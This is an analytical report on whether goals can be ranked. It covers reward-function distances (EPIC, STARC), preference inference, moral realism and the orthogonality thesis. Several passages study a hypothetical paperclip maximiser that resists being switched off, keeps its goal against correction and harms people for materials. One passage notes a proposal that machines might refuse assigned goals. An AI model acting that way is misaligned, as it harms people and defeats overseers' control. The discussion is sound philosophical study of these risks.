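Subtracting one reward function from another, entry by entry, is a misleading way to measure the distance between goals. A function multiplied by a thousand is far from the original by this measure, though the goal is the same. The measure also puts a function and its negative very close together if both are scaled down towards zero, even though they rank all options in opposite order.

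Gleave and colleagues avoid both problems with a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). The first step replaces each reward function with a standard version that shaping does not affect:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

S and S′ are states and A is an action, all drawn at random, and E is the average over them. If shaping raises the potential of state *s* by 1, the reward for leaving *s* falls by 1. The average reward for leaving *s*, which the formula subtracts, also falls by 1, so the two changes cancel.

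The second step calculates the correlation ρ between the two standardised functions over a large sample of possible moves from state to state. The EPIC distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent functions, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. It is a pseudometric, meaning that functions that are not identical can be at distance zero. According to *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025), pseudometrics suit reward functions because reward functions with different values can lead to the same optimal policies.

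Gleave and colleagues compared four reward functions in a grid of nine squares. Two that looked very different were at distance 0, because one was a rescaled and shaped version of the other. Another two were at distance 0.27, although both had the same best route when the agent always moved where it intended. One of these two had a heavy penalty for falling off a "cliff" in the bottom row, so when the agent could slip, the best policy for that function was a longer route along the top row.

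A small EPIC distance limits the damage from pursuing the wrong goal. If an agent follows the best policy for reward function B, the reward it loses as measured by function A is at most a constant times the distance between A and B. The constant depends on whether the sample of moves used to calculate the distance includes those the agent makes. Gleave and colleagues showed how much this matters with Mirage, a reward function identical to the true reward in a maze except near one rarely visited state. The distance between Mirage and the true reward was only 0.017 when the moves came from an agent acting at random, but 0.397 when an expert's moves were added. Agents trained on Mirage scored about −30 by the true reward, compared with about −5 for agents trained on the true reward. Measuring the distance therefore requires someone to choose a sample, as they would choose weights for an overall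 capability score.

Skalse and colleagues designed STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), a family of distances between reward functions, to give stronger guarantees. The calculation removes shaping and the redistribution of reward between next states, divides each function by a measure of its size, and then measures the distance between the results. The distance is zero exactly when two functions put all policies in the same order. A small distance guarantees that the worst-case loss is small relative to the range of reward available, and a large distance guarantees that some pair of policies produces a large loss. EPIC lacks the second guarantee because it can assign a positive distance to functions that order policies identically in every environment.

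Skalse and colleagues prove that any two distances with both guarantees differ by at most constant factors. The goals and the environment therefore nearly determine the distance between two goals, which is more than anyone has proved for an overall score of capability. Constant factors can still change which of two goals is closer to a third. In tests on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, one STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with the actual loss, against 0.778 for EPIC. Changing how the calculation measured size and separation raised the STARC figure to 0.873.

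### Distance without height

A distance between two goals is the same in both directions, so it doesn't show which goal is higher. Skalse and colleagues estimated how far several reward functions for a simulated robot arm were from the intended one. A function with an extra target was at a distance of 1.26, a random function at 1.38 and the exact opposite of the intended function at 1.71. This order looks like a ranking from good to bad only because the distances are measured from the intended function. If they were measured from the opposite function, that one would come first and the intended one last.

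Skalse and colleagues also describe the shape of the space of goals for one-off choices. If we subtract a constant from each utility function so that one chosen outcome has utility 0, then rescale the function to a standard size, the distinct goals form the surface of a sphere, plus its centre.

With three outcomes, the sphere is a circle. Setting forests to 0 leaves two numbers, one for cities and one for paperclips, which we can scale so that their squares add up to 1. The goal of the agent that gave forests 0, cities 4 and paperclips 10 becomes the point with 0.37 for cities and 0.93 for paperclips. The six ways of ranking three outcomes without ties correspond to six arcs of this circle. The points where arcs meet are goals with a tie, and opposite goals lie at opposite ends of a diameter.

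Distances between goals are not enough on their own to rank the goals. If we swap the labels "cities" and "paperclips", the goal of having cities becomes the goal of having paperclips, and every distance stays the same. A ranking based only on distances would also have to stay the same, so it could not put one of the two goals above the other. We could choose human welfare as the top goal and rank every goal by its distance from it, but a paperclip maximiser could do the same with paperclips, and the distances would not favour either choice.

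The centre is the only point that stands out. It represents the utility function that gives every outcome the same value, so an agent with this goal doesn't care about anything.

### Orderings that rank something else

Goals also differ in ways that the distances between them do not measure. They could be ordered by description length, the number of bits in the shortest program that computes a goal's utility function. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, note that this length depends on the programming language, as universal intelligence does.

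Even if everyone agreed on a language, ordering goals by description length would not order them by worth. Adding a minus sign to a program for any goal gives a program for the opposite goal, so the two have almost the same length. Relieving suffering and causing as much of it as possible would therefore be close together in the ordering, though they are as far apart as two goals can be on the sphere. Caring about nothing would rank as one of the simplest goals. Description length might still help predict which goals a search for simple programs would find first.

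Goals could also be ordered by computational tractability, since some make it easy to work out what to do and others need calculations that no computer could finish. Computer scientists classify problem X as no harder than problem Y if a method for solving Y would also solve X with little extra work. Such comparisons give a partial order that doesn't depend on an evaluator. But goals seldom come as well-defined problems, and their difficulty depends on the surroundings and on what counts as good enough. An ordering by tractability would often put destructive goals ahead of constructive ones, since demolishing a city, for example, is easier than building one that people enjoy living in.

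Goals also differ in how much capability an agent needs to represent them. An animal with no grasp of mathematics can't value a proof for its elegance. If we rank goals by the least capable agent that could have them, valuing mathematical elegance would rank above wanting to stay warm. This ordering has the same gaps as the ordering of capability, because two goals may need different abilities that can't be ranked. It also puts some terrible goals near the top. Someone who wants to humiliate a rival has to understand what the rival feels, which takes much the same ability as wanting to comfort them.

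### Why unanimity does not rank goals

Blackwell's order ranks sources of information by agreement among all possible decision-makers. The following argument that such agreement cannot also rank goals is this report's own.

In this example, three equally capable agents each get the same factory in turn, with nobody else around to react. One wants paperclips, one staples and one human welfare. Each column of the table shows how well the results meet one of the three goals.

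| The agent wants | Score by paperclips | Score by staples | Score by human welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Staples | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Human welfare | 2 | 1 | 10 |

Suppose that an agent's scores double when its capability doubles. The paperclip, staple and welfare agents then each score 20 in the column for their own goal. Each agent, judging by its own goal, therefore favours more capability for itself. The three also agree on which direction is "more capability", as an ordering requires.

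Each agent would also rather keep its own goal than exchange it for another, because the highest score in every column belongs to the agent whose goal the column measures. These preferences give no common ranking, since each agent favors a different goal. When two goals lead to different results, each does better by its own standard, so no goal ranks above another by the standards of all possible goals.

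The argument resembles Leike and Hutter's proof that every policy is Pareto optimal, but it needs no specially built environment. Each goal already provides a standard by which, among equally capable agents, the one with that goal does best.

Weaker forms of agreement don't help. If the agents vote on each pair of rows in the table, human welfare wins, because the paperclip agent prefers two paperclips to none and the staple agent prefers one staple to none. But the result depends on which goals are included. Every possible goal has an opposite, with the signs of its utilities reversed, and agents with opposite goals vote opposite ways. If all possible goals get equal weight, every pair ties. Adding up the scores fails because the totals depend on each column's scale. Human welfare has the highest total, with 13 against 10 for each of the others, but multiplying the paperclip column by ten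 changes the totals to 100 for paperclips, 10 for staples and 31 for human welfare. Rescaling doesn't change any agent's goal, so neither set of totals is more correct than the other.

The contrast with capability holds only if each agent judges its own capability, or that of a tool it controls. A philanthropist has no reason to want a paperclip maximiser to become more capable, since it might turn farmland into factories. If agents with every possible goal judged the same independent agent, they wouldn't all agree that it should be more capable either.

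The assumptions can fail in several ways:

- Agents may not be equally capable. If the welfare agent were six times as capable as the paperclip agent, it would make 12 paperclips as a by-product, and the paperclip column would favour it.
- Other agents may react. If people switched off any machine that openly wanted paperclips but left the welfare agent running, the welfare agent would produce more paperclips. This would rank goals by how acceptable they are to whoever is nearby, and in a society of paperclip maximisers the order would reverse.
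- More capability can harm the agent that has it, for instance if rivals attack anyone who looks strong. Some goals also refer to the agent's own abilities, like the wish to be stupid.
- An agent may not want to keep its present goal. People who suspect that they are wrong about what matters may want to acquire better aims. One could describe them as having a deeper goal, such as doing whatever is right, and that goal would rank itself first. But a utility function over a fixed list of outcomes may not capture it.

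The argument is also compatible with a ranking of goals that does not depend on agreement. If some goals are better as a matter of moral fact, they are better whether or not a paperclip maximiser would agree.

### What behaviour reveals about goals

So far, each agent's goal has been given. In practice, an observer often has to infer both an agent's goal and its competence from the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that an observer cannot separate the two using behaviour alone.

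"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) models an agent as a reward function paired with a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's rationality, biases and mistakes. A pair fits the observed behaviour if its planner turns its reward function into the observed policy.

Suppose a commuter takes an umbrella whenever rain is likely and leaves it at home otherwise. At least five pairs fit:

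| How the commuter plans | What the commuter wants |
|---|---|
| Picks the best action for the goal | To stay dry |
| Picks the worst action for the goal | To get wet |
| Follows fixed habits and ignores any goal | Nothing |
| Picks the action with the most immediate reward | To do exactly what the commuter in fact does |
| Picks the action with the least immediate reward | To avoid doing exactly that |

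The construction in the second row works for every agent. If a planner with reward function R produces a policy, the reversed planner with reward function −R produces the same policy, because the two reversals cancel out. More generally, any reward function fits any policy, since a planner can ignore the reward function and output the policy anyway. More observation wouldn't identify the reward function, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation.

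Occam's razor does not settle the matter either. Running the planner on the reward function yields the policy, so no pair can have a description much shorter than the policy's own. The habit-following commuter almost reaches this minimum, because the planner is just the policy and the reward function is zero everywhere. The pairs in the last two rows also come close. The reversed pair is only a few instructions longer than the pair it reverses. These results require a programming language that can express such simple operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that the simplicity test still fails when it counts running time as well as length.

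They also argue that the pair most people would consider correct is longer than these degenerate ones, because it must include detailed information about human error. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. This claim about length is a conjecture with qualitative support, not a theorem. But the reversed pair alone shows that simplicity doesn't reliably distinguish a goal from its opposite.

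People nevertheless work out one another's goals every day, and they often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann explain this by shared "normative assumptions" about which goals are plausible and what counts as roughly rational. A follow-up by one of them, *normative assumptions need not be complex*, argues that fairly simple assumptions could pick out a reasonable reward function. Critics have objected that the original argument proves too much, because the history of the universe can also be split into laws of nature and starting conditions in degenerate ways, yet physicists still have good reasons to believe in particular laws. The objection suggests that failing a simplicity test is weak evidence against the reality of goals, though it doesn't supply one that works for them.

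The result matters more if capability means skill at achieving one's own goals, because the commuter could then be perfectly competent or perfectly incompetent. If capability means getting results on specified tasks, an observer can measure it without knowing what the agent wants. For example, a chess program that beats every opponent is good at winning at chess, even if its play could also be described as a failed attempt to lose.

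### Trading probability against utility

A related problem arises even if everyone agrees that the agent is rational. Its choices depend on its beliefs as well as its goals, and an observer can move some of the content of one into the other. Suppose a farmer has to choose between rice and wheat without knowing whether the year will be wet or dry. Two descriptions of the farmer are:

| | Probability of a wet year | Rice, wet | Rice, dry | Wheat, wet | Wheat, dry | Expected utility of rice | Expected utility of wheat |
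|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description 1 | 1/2 | 12 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Description 2 | 2/3 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 3⅓ |

Description 2 doubles the odds of a wet year and halves every utility in wet years. Each crop's expected utility becomes two thirds of what it was, so rice still has the highest. Adding other crops wouldn't make the two descriptions disagree, because multiplying all the expected utilities by the same positive number never changes which is highest. New evidence, such as a weather forecast, won't tell the descriptions apart either, because it changes the odds of a wet year by the same factor in both, and the farmer's later choices still match.

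This trade-off requires the altered utility to depend on the state of the world. Suppose the original utilities were tonnes of grain. In description 2, a tonne is worth half as much in a wet year as in a dry one. Requiring a tonne to have the same value in both years would rule out description 2, but the farmer's choices can't justify that requirement. Under either description, the farmer doesn't mind whether a ticket pays 10 tonnes in a wet year or 10 tonnes in a dry year. In description 2, this is because 2/3 × 5 equals 1/3 × 10, so the farmer's indifference doesn't prove even odds.

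Abram Demski developed a version of the trade-off in *probability is real and value is complex*. He used Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker's decision theory, in which agents have preferences between events rather than arbitrary gambles. If each event is plotted with its probability on one axis and its probability times its value on the other, certain rotations of the plot change both the probabilities and the values but preserve every preference. One commenter on the post concluded that an agent can have an expected value for everything without having a utility function that those values come from.

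Jessica Taylor uses the trade-off to argue against strong orthogonality. She argues that beliefs do not vary independently of intelligence, since more intelligent agents tend to revise theirs. If an observer can redescribe beliefs as values, it is doubtful that values do either. This is one of several arguments for her view that goals and intelligence are partly entangled, and she considers it weaker than her argument from the limits of real reasoning. She anticipates the reply that some parts of an agent's beliefs may be as independent of intelligence as its values are.

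The trade-off also has limits that matter for the orthogonality thesis. It preserves every choice, so it cannot make a dangerous agent safe. One could describe a paperclip maximiser as a benevolent agent that unshakeably believes people need paperclips. It would still be highly capable and would still turn the farmland into paperclips, so humans would still have reason to fear it. Beliefs can also be wrong about the world in a way that utilities can't. If half of all years are wet, a farmer who believes that two thirds are wet is mistaken, even if the choice of crops never reveals the mistake.

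### Facts that behaviour does not show

These results show that different internal arrangements can produce the same behaviour, as they can in much simpler machines. They don't show that an agent has no particular goal. Two calculators can give identical answers while one looks up products in a table and the other adds repeatedly. Nobody could tell from the answers which calculator used which method, but opening the cases would show it.

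Armstrong and Mindermann make the same point with a poker game. Alice has a full house of kings and tens, which only four tens would beat, and Bob has been playing very confidently. She calls his bet instead of folding. She may want his money, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and in this hand the two goals are exact opposites. Two different decision procedures can lead to this call. If she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above one half, she seems to want the money. If she estimates it from Bob's manner and calls when it is *below* one half, she seems to want him to win.

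Looking inside an agent settles the question only if the observer knows what the parts represent. A variable labelled "chance of winning" might track something else, and a human brain has no labels. In practice, the observer could watch Alice play other games, such as ones where she already knows Bob's cards. But Armstrong and Mindermann note that people who interpret such evidence already rely on many normative assumptions.

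Some agents have a clear division between the search for actions and the goal. A simple program for noughts and crosses can contain one part that searches through possible moves and another that scores a finished game as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Reversing the signs makes the program play to lose, using the same search. Chess programs divide less cleanly because they can't search to the end of most games. They have to score unfinished positions, and those scores combine the aim of winning with estimates of which positions tend to lead to a win. A stronger program may have better estimates, so its scores can differ from a weaker program's even though both aim to win.

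## Whether a goal can be bad apart from anyone's evaluation

Moral facts might rank some goals above others, even though the distances between goals and agreement among agents do not. If some goals are worse than others regardless of what anyone thinks of them, then goals have a natural ordering that no vote among possible agents would reveal. Defenders of the orthogonality thesis often set this idea aside by saying that maximising paperclips is bad only by human standards, but that does not settle what makes something bad.

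### Three accounts of badness

On what we can call the attitude account, a goal is bad because people disapprove of it, or would if they thought about it carefully. On the fixed-standard account, "bad" names a particular standard, roughly one that counts suffering, death and wasted lives against an outcome. Humans use that standard, and a paperclip maximiser uses a different one. On the authority account, badness is a fact that any mind could discover and that gives every mind, including a paperclip maximiser, a reason to act differently.

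A thought experiment separates the three. Suppose a drug in the water supply makes everyone love paperclips and stop caring about anything else.

| Account | Would a world of paperclips then be bad? | Does a paperclip maximiser disagree with undrugged people about what is bad? |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | Not by the attitudes people would then have | No, it just wants something else |
| Fixed standard | Yes, though nobody would mind | No, it acts on a different standard |
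| Authority | Yes, and everyone would be making a mistake | Yes, if it denies that paperclips are bad |

The attitude account seems to imply that the drug is acceptable once it has worked, which seems to count against the account. Some philosophers who base ethics on attitudes have an answer. Simon Blackburn holds that calling something wrong expresses an attitude rather than reporting one. Someone today can therefore condemn the drugged world, including the contentment of the people in it.

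The fixed-standard account is harder to classify. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants, and the fixed-standard account technically qualifies. A world of paperclips would still contain no happiness if everyone lost interest in happiness, just as seven would still be prime. But the account doesn't give goals a natural ordering. A paperclip maximiser could coin a word for its own standard, and truths about that standard would be just as independent of anyone's wishes. Only the authority account, which puts one standard above the rest, would give goals a natural ordering.

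### Hume on reason and desire

David Hume gave the classic argument against such authority in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He argued that reason discovers what is true and false. A belief can be false because it represents the world as being a certain way, but a desire doesn't represent anything, so it can't be false and reason has nothing in it to correct. Hume concluded that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger, or to choose one's own ruin to spare a stranger some slight discomfort.

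He allowed that people loosely call a desire unreasonable in two cases. It may depend on a false belief, as when someone flees a garden hose they mistake for a snake, or it may lead someone to choose means that won't work. In both cases the mistake is in the belief. A paperclip maximiser with accurate beliefs and effective plans makes neither mistake.

Hume also complained that writers on morality slide from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be. In Yudkowsky's example, "It is sunny outside" doesn't imply "I ought to go outside" without a further premise, such as that it is better to be warm than cold. This gap shows only that moral claims don't follow from non-moral ones by logic alone, so there could still be moral facts of their own kind.

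Hume's argument about desire may prove too much. Suppose a woman is cold and wants a fire above all else. She knows that striking the match in her hand would light one, but she doesn't strike it. If reason corrects only beliefs, she isn't being irrational, because all her beliefs are true. Christine Korsgaard argued along these lines in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997). Anyone who thinks the woman is irrational has accepted that reason applies to actions as well as beliefs, and needs a new argument that it doesn't apply to goals.

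That is a serious problem for Hume's theory of reason, but the orthogonality thesis does not depend on that theory. Armstrong calls the thesis a narrower analogue of Hume's view, because it replaces "reason" and "morality" with the thinner notions of intelligence and final goals. The woman with the match is bad at getting what she wants, whether or not she is irrational. The thesis requires only that an agent can be good at getting what it wants when it wants paperclips. Yudkowsky likewise relies only on a weak version of Hume's distinction, which is that a mind can investigate a large body of plain fact, such as how many paperclips a given factory would produce, without using any notion like "ought".

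### Better by which ordering?

Yudkowsky treats every use of "better" as an appeal to some ordering, and he offers two ways of applying this to a paperclip maximiser. In the simpler one, "makes more paperclips" has the same role in the machine's reasoning as "better" has in ours. He thinks this misleads people because it makes the machine sound like an opponent in a debate about values, so they wonder why such a clever opponent hasn't noticed that the human ordering is better justified.

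In the picture he prefers, the machine considers only factual questions, such as how many paperclips an action would lead to and which action would lead to a great many. When it takes a person apart for raw materials, it has no opinion about the value of human life. When it rewrites its own program, it calculates how many paperclips the new program would produce and never considers whether the new program is justified. A moral argument doesn't sway the machine because it contradicts none of the machine's beliefs.

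This is the fixed-standard account applied to a machine, and Yudkowsky illustrated it with a parable, *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2008). The Pebblesorters are a species that cares only about building correct heaps of pebbles and scattering incorrect ones. They consider heaps of 23 and 29 correct. The reader can work out that a correct heap has a prime number of pebbles, but no Pebblesorter has. An ancient leader declared a heap of 91 (7 × 13) correct, and over the centuries educated opinion turned against him. Two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957 (19 × 103) until a philosopher displayed a heap of 103 beside a heap of 19.

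The Pebblesorters are about to build artificial minds. A few cynics warn that a machine might settle on heaps of 8. Everyone else finds that absurd, because they think a planet-sized mind would easily see that 8 is incorrect. They think even a machine programmed to build heaps of 91 would notice the error as it became more intelligent, and would rewrite its goal. Their evidence looks good, since richer and better educated civilisations have agreed about more heaps, while their nearest animal relatives make only heaps of 2 and 3 and occasionally, by mistake, 9.

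Pebblesorters build more correct heaps as they learn more because they share a standard and learn to apply it more accurately. It doesn't follow that any intelligent machine would do the same. A machine whose goal is to build heaps of 91 would know the factors of 91 better than they do and still keep building those heaps. Education may likewise improve people's values by helping them see what follows from concerns they already have. This possibility weakens the case for treating human moral progress as a sign of what any intelligent mind would come to value.

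A reader of the parable objected that a superintelligent machine would quickly see that the Pebblesorters were talking about primes, so if they told it to build "correct" heaps, it would build the right ones. That is true if the machine's goal is to do what they mean by "correct", but a machine whose goal is to build heaps of 91 would still build them, even if it understood what the Pebblesorters meant.

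Yudkowsky's parable has a more serious limitation as an argument against the authority account. Its effect depends on the fact that nobody thinks prime heaps matter. Someone who believes suffering matters in a way pebbles don't can deny that humans are in the Pebblesorters' position. *Orthogonality*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, tells a similar story about aliens who value prime numbers of stones in their nests, and adds that the aliens are not confused or factually incorrect. A moral realist can agree that the aliens have made no error about stones but still think they have missed what is worth caring about.

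### Parfit's hedonist and Street's eccentrics

Derek Parfit tried to show that some preferences are irrational even when they involve no factual error. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagines a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to those on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a slight pain on any other day. He knows how much the agony will hurt, that he will be the one who feels it, and that the calendar is a human convention. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would.

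Most people find this preference crazy. If they are right, desires can be irrational as well as beliefs, and wanting to fill the world with paperclips might be irrational in the same way.

The man's behaviour is crazy partly because his preferences conflict over time. On Monday he would accept £1 to move a painful operation from Wednesday to Tuesday, and on Tuesday, once the pain had begun, he would pay £100 to stop it, which he could have foreseen. This conflict would be a fault whatever he cared about. Now suppose someone gives no weight to Tuesday pain on any day, including Tuesday. This person never reverses a decision, and nobody can make money out of them. If they still seem irrational, it must be because their distinction between Tuesday and other days is arbitrary.

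Sharon Street denied that even this is a mistake. *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) discusses a group of "ideally coherent eccentrics" whom philosophers have invented, including a man who wants only to count blades of grass and a version of the emperor Caligula who wants only to make others suffer. She holds that what someone has reason to do depends on what follows from that person's own values and the facts. A fully coherent Caligula would therefore have no reason to stop, though everyone else would have excellent reasons to stop him. She suggests that people resist this because they picture an ordinary human with a strange quirk, who would probably be confused or ill, whereas a truly coherent eccentric would be more like a visitor from another planet.

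Parfit's side can reasonably reply that the eccentric's Tuesday pain feels exactly like anyone else's, and that its awfulness seems reason enough to avoid it, however carefully one imagines the person who doesn't care. Street can answer that creatures with our evolutionary history would be expected to have this conviction, since ancestors who ignored injuries one day a week would have left fewer descendants. She had argued earlier that moral realists need to explain why evolution would have shaped human values to fit independent moral facts. Realists have offered explanations, but none is generally accepted.

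Bostrom doesn't take sides on Parfit's case. He is willing to grant that indifference to future Tuesdays is irrational, as long as it isn't necessarily unintelligent. The man could be superb at prediction and planning while basing his plans on a strange preference. Bostrom therefore formulated the thesis in terms of intelligence rather than "rationality", which some philosophers take to include having sensible aims.

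### Gewirth's argument from agency

Kantian philosophers take a more ambitious route. They try to show that anyone who acts at all is already committed to morality, so that an immoral agent contradicts itself. Alan Gewirth worked out one of the most detailed versions in *Reason and Morality* (1978). In outline:

1. Anyone who acts for a purpose regards that purpose as good, at least by the standard they are acting on.
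2. Nobody can achieve purposes without some freedom and well-being, so every agent must regard its own freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
3. Every agent must therefore hold that others ought not to take these away, which amounts to claiming a right to them.
4. The agent's ground for this claim is that it has purposes to pursue. Others have purposes too, so the agent must grant them the same right.

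A paperclip maximiser needs its computers and the freedom to run its factories. If Gewirth is right, it can't coherently object to people switching it off while denying that people have any right to live.

The argument is most open to attack at step 3. A chess player needs her queen and doesn't want her opponent to take it, but she doesn't think he ought to leave it alone. A paperclip maximiser can guard its factories in the same way, without supposing that people have any reason to spare them. A defender of Gewirth might insist that the machine must at least judge that, by its own standard, people ought not to interfere. The parallel judgement about people is then that, by *their* standard, the machine ought not to interfere with them. The machine can accept that judgement and still interfere with people. A machine of the kind Yudkowsky describes makes no claims about what anyone ought to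 do, so interfering wouldn't contradict anything it claims.

### Would a great mathematician discover morality?

A third argument for authority is based on knowledge. A machine able to take over the world would have to know calculus and know that no bachelor can be married. Numbers and impossibilities can't be observed, so the machine must be able to work out abstract truths by thinking. If there are moral truths, the argument goes, it would find them too, since it would be odd for its understanding to fail in that one area.

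The comparison leaves out why capable machines learn mathematics. A machine that gets its arithmetic wrong builds factories that don't work and makes fewer paperclips. A machine with no grasp of morality, or a false theory of it, can make just as many paperclips as long as it can predict what people will do.

But usefulness can't fully explain what minds come to know, because mathematicians know a great deal about infinite sets that has no known practical use. A mind can acquire an ability for practical reasons and then use it to understand much else, perhaps even morality.

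A stronger reply is that reasoning can settle a mathematical question by exposing a contradiction, and nobody has found a contradiction in wanting only paperclips. If someone denies that 91 is 7 times 13, a short calculation shows the contradiction. Morality may be more like geometry than arithmetic. One system of geometry allows exactly one parallel to a line through a point outside it, and another allows many. Both systems are consistent if either is, and a mathematician can master both without choosing between them. Similarly, a machine could work out everything that follows from a standard of human welfare and everything that follows from a standard of paperclips.

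Moral realists disagree about whether reasoning leads every mind to moral truth. Some think that careful thought does more than remove contradictions, and that anyone who properly understands what pain is will see that it is bad. Others think that reasoning mainly makes starting convictions more coherent. On that view, a mind that began with alien convictions could reason without error and never arrive at the truth about morality.

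Even a machine that did arrive at moral truths might not care about them. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, which argues against the orthogonality thesis on other grounds, concedes that an entity could map human morality perfectly without adopting it as a goal. The argument from mathematics concerns what an intelligent mind would know, so it needs a second argument to show that this knowledge would change what the mind does.

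### Müller and Cannon on two senses of intelligence

Müller and Cannon argue that the word "intelligence" changes meaning between the two claims in the usual argument for existential risk from AI. In the claim that superintelligent AI would escape human control, it means general intelligence, the human kind but more of it. In the orthogonality thesis, it means instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding means to a given goal. They are prepared to accept each claim in its own sense of the word, but combining the two would then be a fallacy of equivocation.

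Müller and Cannon argue that using general intelligence throughout doesn't help, because humans can think about their goals and sometimes revise them on ethical grounds, and a mind that far surpassed humans could do so too. Using instrumental intelligence throughout also fails. Programs that play Go at a superhuman level are no threat, because they never consider anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, a game-playing machine would have to look beyond the game and realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could win by bribing its opponent. Müller and Cannon compare this to the difference between a foot soldier, who carries out orders, and a general, who keeps reconsidering what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. They ask why a machine that can widen its view that far would stop just before it reached its own goals.

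Müller and Cannon list thoughts that an imaginary Go machine might have. Believers in AI risk assume that it could think "I should kill all humans because that would improve my chances of winning", but apparently assume that it could not think "Keeping a promise is better than not keeping it" or "Some goals are better than others". Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary.

Häggström (2021) replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that the list mixes two kinds of access. A thought is weakly accessible to a machine if the machine can consider whether it is true, and strongly accessible if the machine can also conclude that it is. Everything on the list is weakly accessible to a superintelligence. But greater intelligence can make a false thought less strongly accessible, just as cleverer people are less likely to conclude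 that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "wins more games of Go", then it is false that keeping a promise is better when everything else is equal, and a clever machine will see this.

Several of the supposedly inaccessible thoughts are ordinary predictions or practical advice. "World domination would involve suppression of others" is a prediction that a machine planning to dominate the world would need to make. "Consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones" is sound advice for almost any agent, since one with inconsistent goals may undo its own work. The remaining thoughts, such as "Some goals are better than others", contain an evaluative word whose standard is unspecified. On the fixed-standard account, the machine can agree with such a thought once someone specifies the standard, but its agreement implies nothing about what it will do.

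Häggström also considers why a superintelligence with the goal of making paperclips might keep it. Such a machine could reflect on its goal, and sometimes would. But it would judge any alternative, such as preserving ecosystems, by how many paperclips would result from adopting it, so its present goal would usually rank first. He allows for exceptions. For example, a stronger machine might threaten to smash every paperclip it could find unless the paperclip maximiser changed its goal, and offer 10^17 paperclips if it did. The maximiser would then change its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

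Häggström partly concedes one reply open to Müller and Cannon. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a paperclip maximiser couldn't abandon its goal by appealing to a more fundamental measure of value. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have been a true paperclip maximiser, because its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. He admits this answer is somewhat circular, since it assumes that a highly intelligent machine can have a fixed final goal, which is part of what he is trying to defend.

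The charge of equivocation fails, I would judge it fair to say of the possibility claim, once "intelligence" means capability throughout.

A machine that gets results over a wide enough range of tasks would be hard to control, and getting results includes looking beyond the immediate task whenever that helps. This ability doesn't require the machine to judge its final goal by some other standard. Human reflection shows that some intelligent minds revise their goals, often by appealing to other things they already care about, but not that every intelligent mind must. Müller and Cannon's evidence is stronger against the assumption that the AI systems people actually build will have one fixed goal and never question it.

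### Judging goals as part of intelligence

One could also define intelligence so that a paperclip maximiser doesn't count as intelligent. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) call the view that intelligence is only a means to whatever ends an agent has the "instrumentality thesis". They point out that adopting this view is a choice. Intelligence is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as "healthy" does. An alternative conception would treat the ability to work out which goals are worth pursuing as a form of intelligence. Machines with that ability could question the goals people assign them and sometimes refuse. The paper argues that whether we want such machines is a question of values.

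Their description of the choice is fair, but in a footnote they wrongly equate the instrumentality thesis with the orthogonality thesis. The instrumentality thesis only defines intelligence, and someone could accept the definition and still think some combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible.

Changing the definition of intelligence doesn't change what a machine can do. Yudkowsky makes this point about a machine that can build Dyson spheres, vast structures that capture the energy of a star. If it turns people into paperclips, it matters little whether philosophers call it intelligent. One can restate the orthogonality thesis in terms of capability, and the same dispute remains.

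The wider definition also makes it harder to rank minds without an evaluator. To score a machine on its judgement of goals, an examiner needs a list of goals worth pursuing. Unless the authority account is true, the examiner has to choose that list, so the ordering of intelligence depends on a standard for goals. Part of the proposed ability can be tested without such a standard, because an examiner can check whether a machine notices that two of its goals conflict, or that one rests on a false belief, without deciding which goals are good.

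### Which combinations are consistent

Moral realism and the orthogonality thesis are separate claims, and each can be true or false whatever the truth about the other.

| | Almost any goal can accompany high intelligence | Many goals cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Moral realism is true | Some highly intelligent agents miss the moral facts or don't act on them | Every sufficiently intelligent agent finds the moral facts and acts on them |
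| Moral realism is false | No moral facts exist, and nothing else limits goals | Something other than moral facts limits goals |

Bostrom defends the top left combination. He argues that even if there are moral facts that move anyone who fully grasps them, an agent could be excellent at planning and lack the faculty needed to grasp them. He also gives three other ways the thesis could survive if beliefs alone can motivate. An agent might have standing desires strong enough to override any motivation that came from its beliefs. High intelligence might not bring the relevant beliefs with it. Or a powerful system might be so alien that it has nothing like human beliefs and desires. Bostrom doesn't prove that any of these possibilities is actual, but someone who wants to refute the thesis by appeal to moral facts has to exclude them all.

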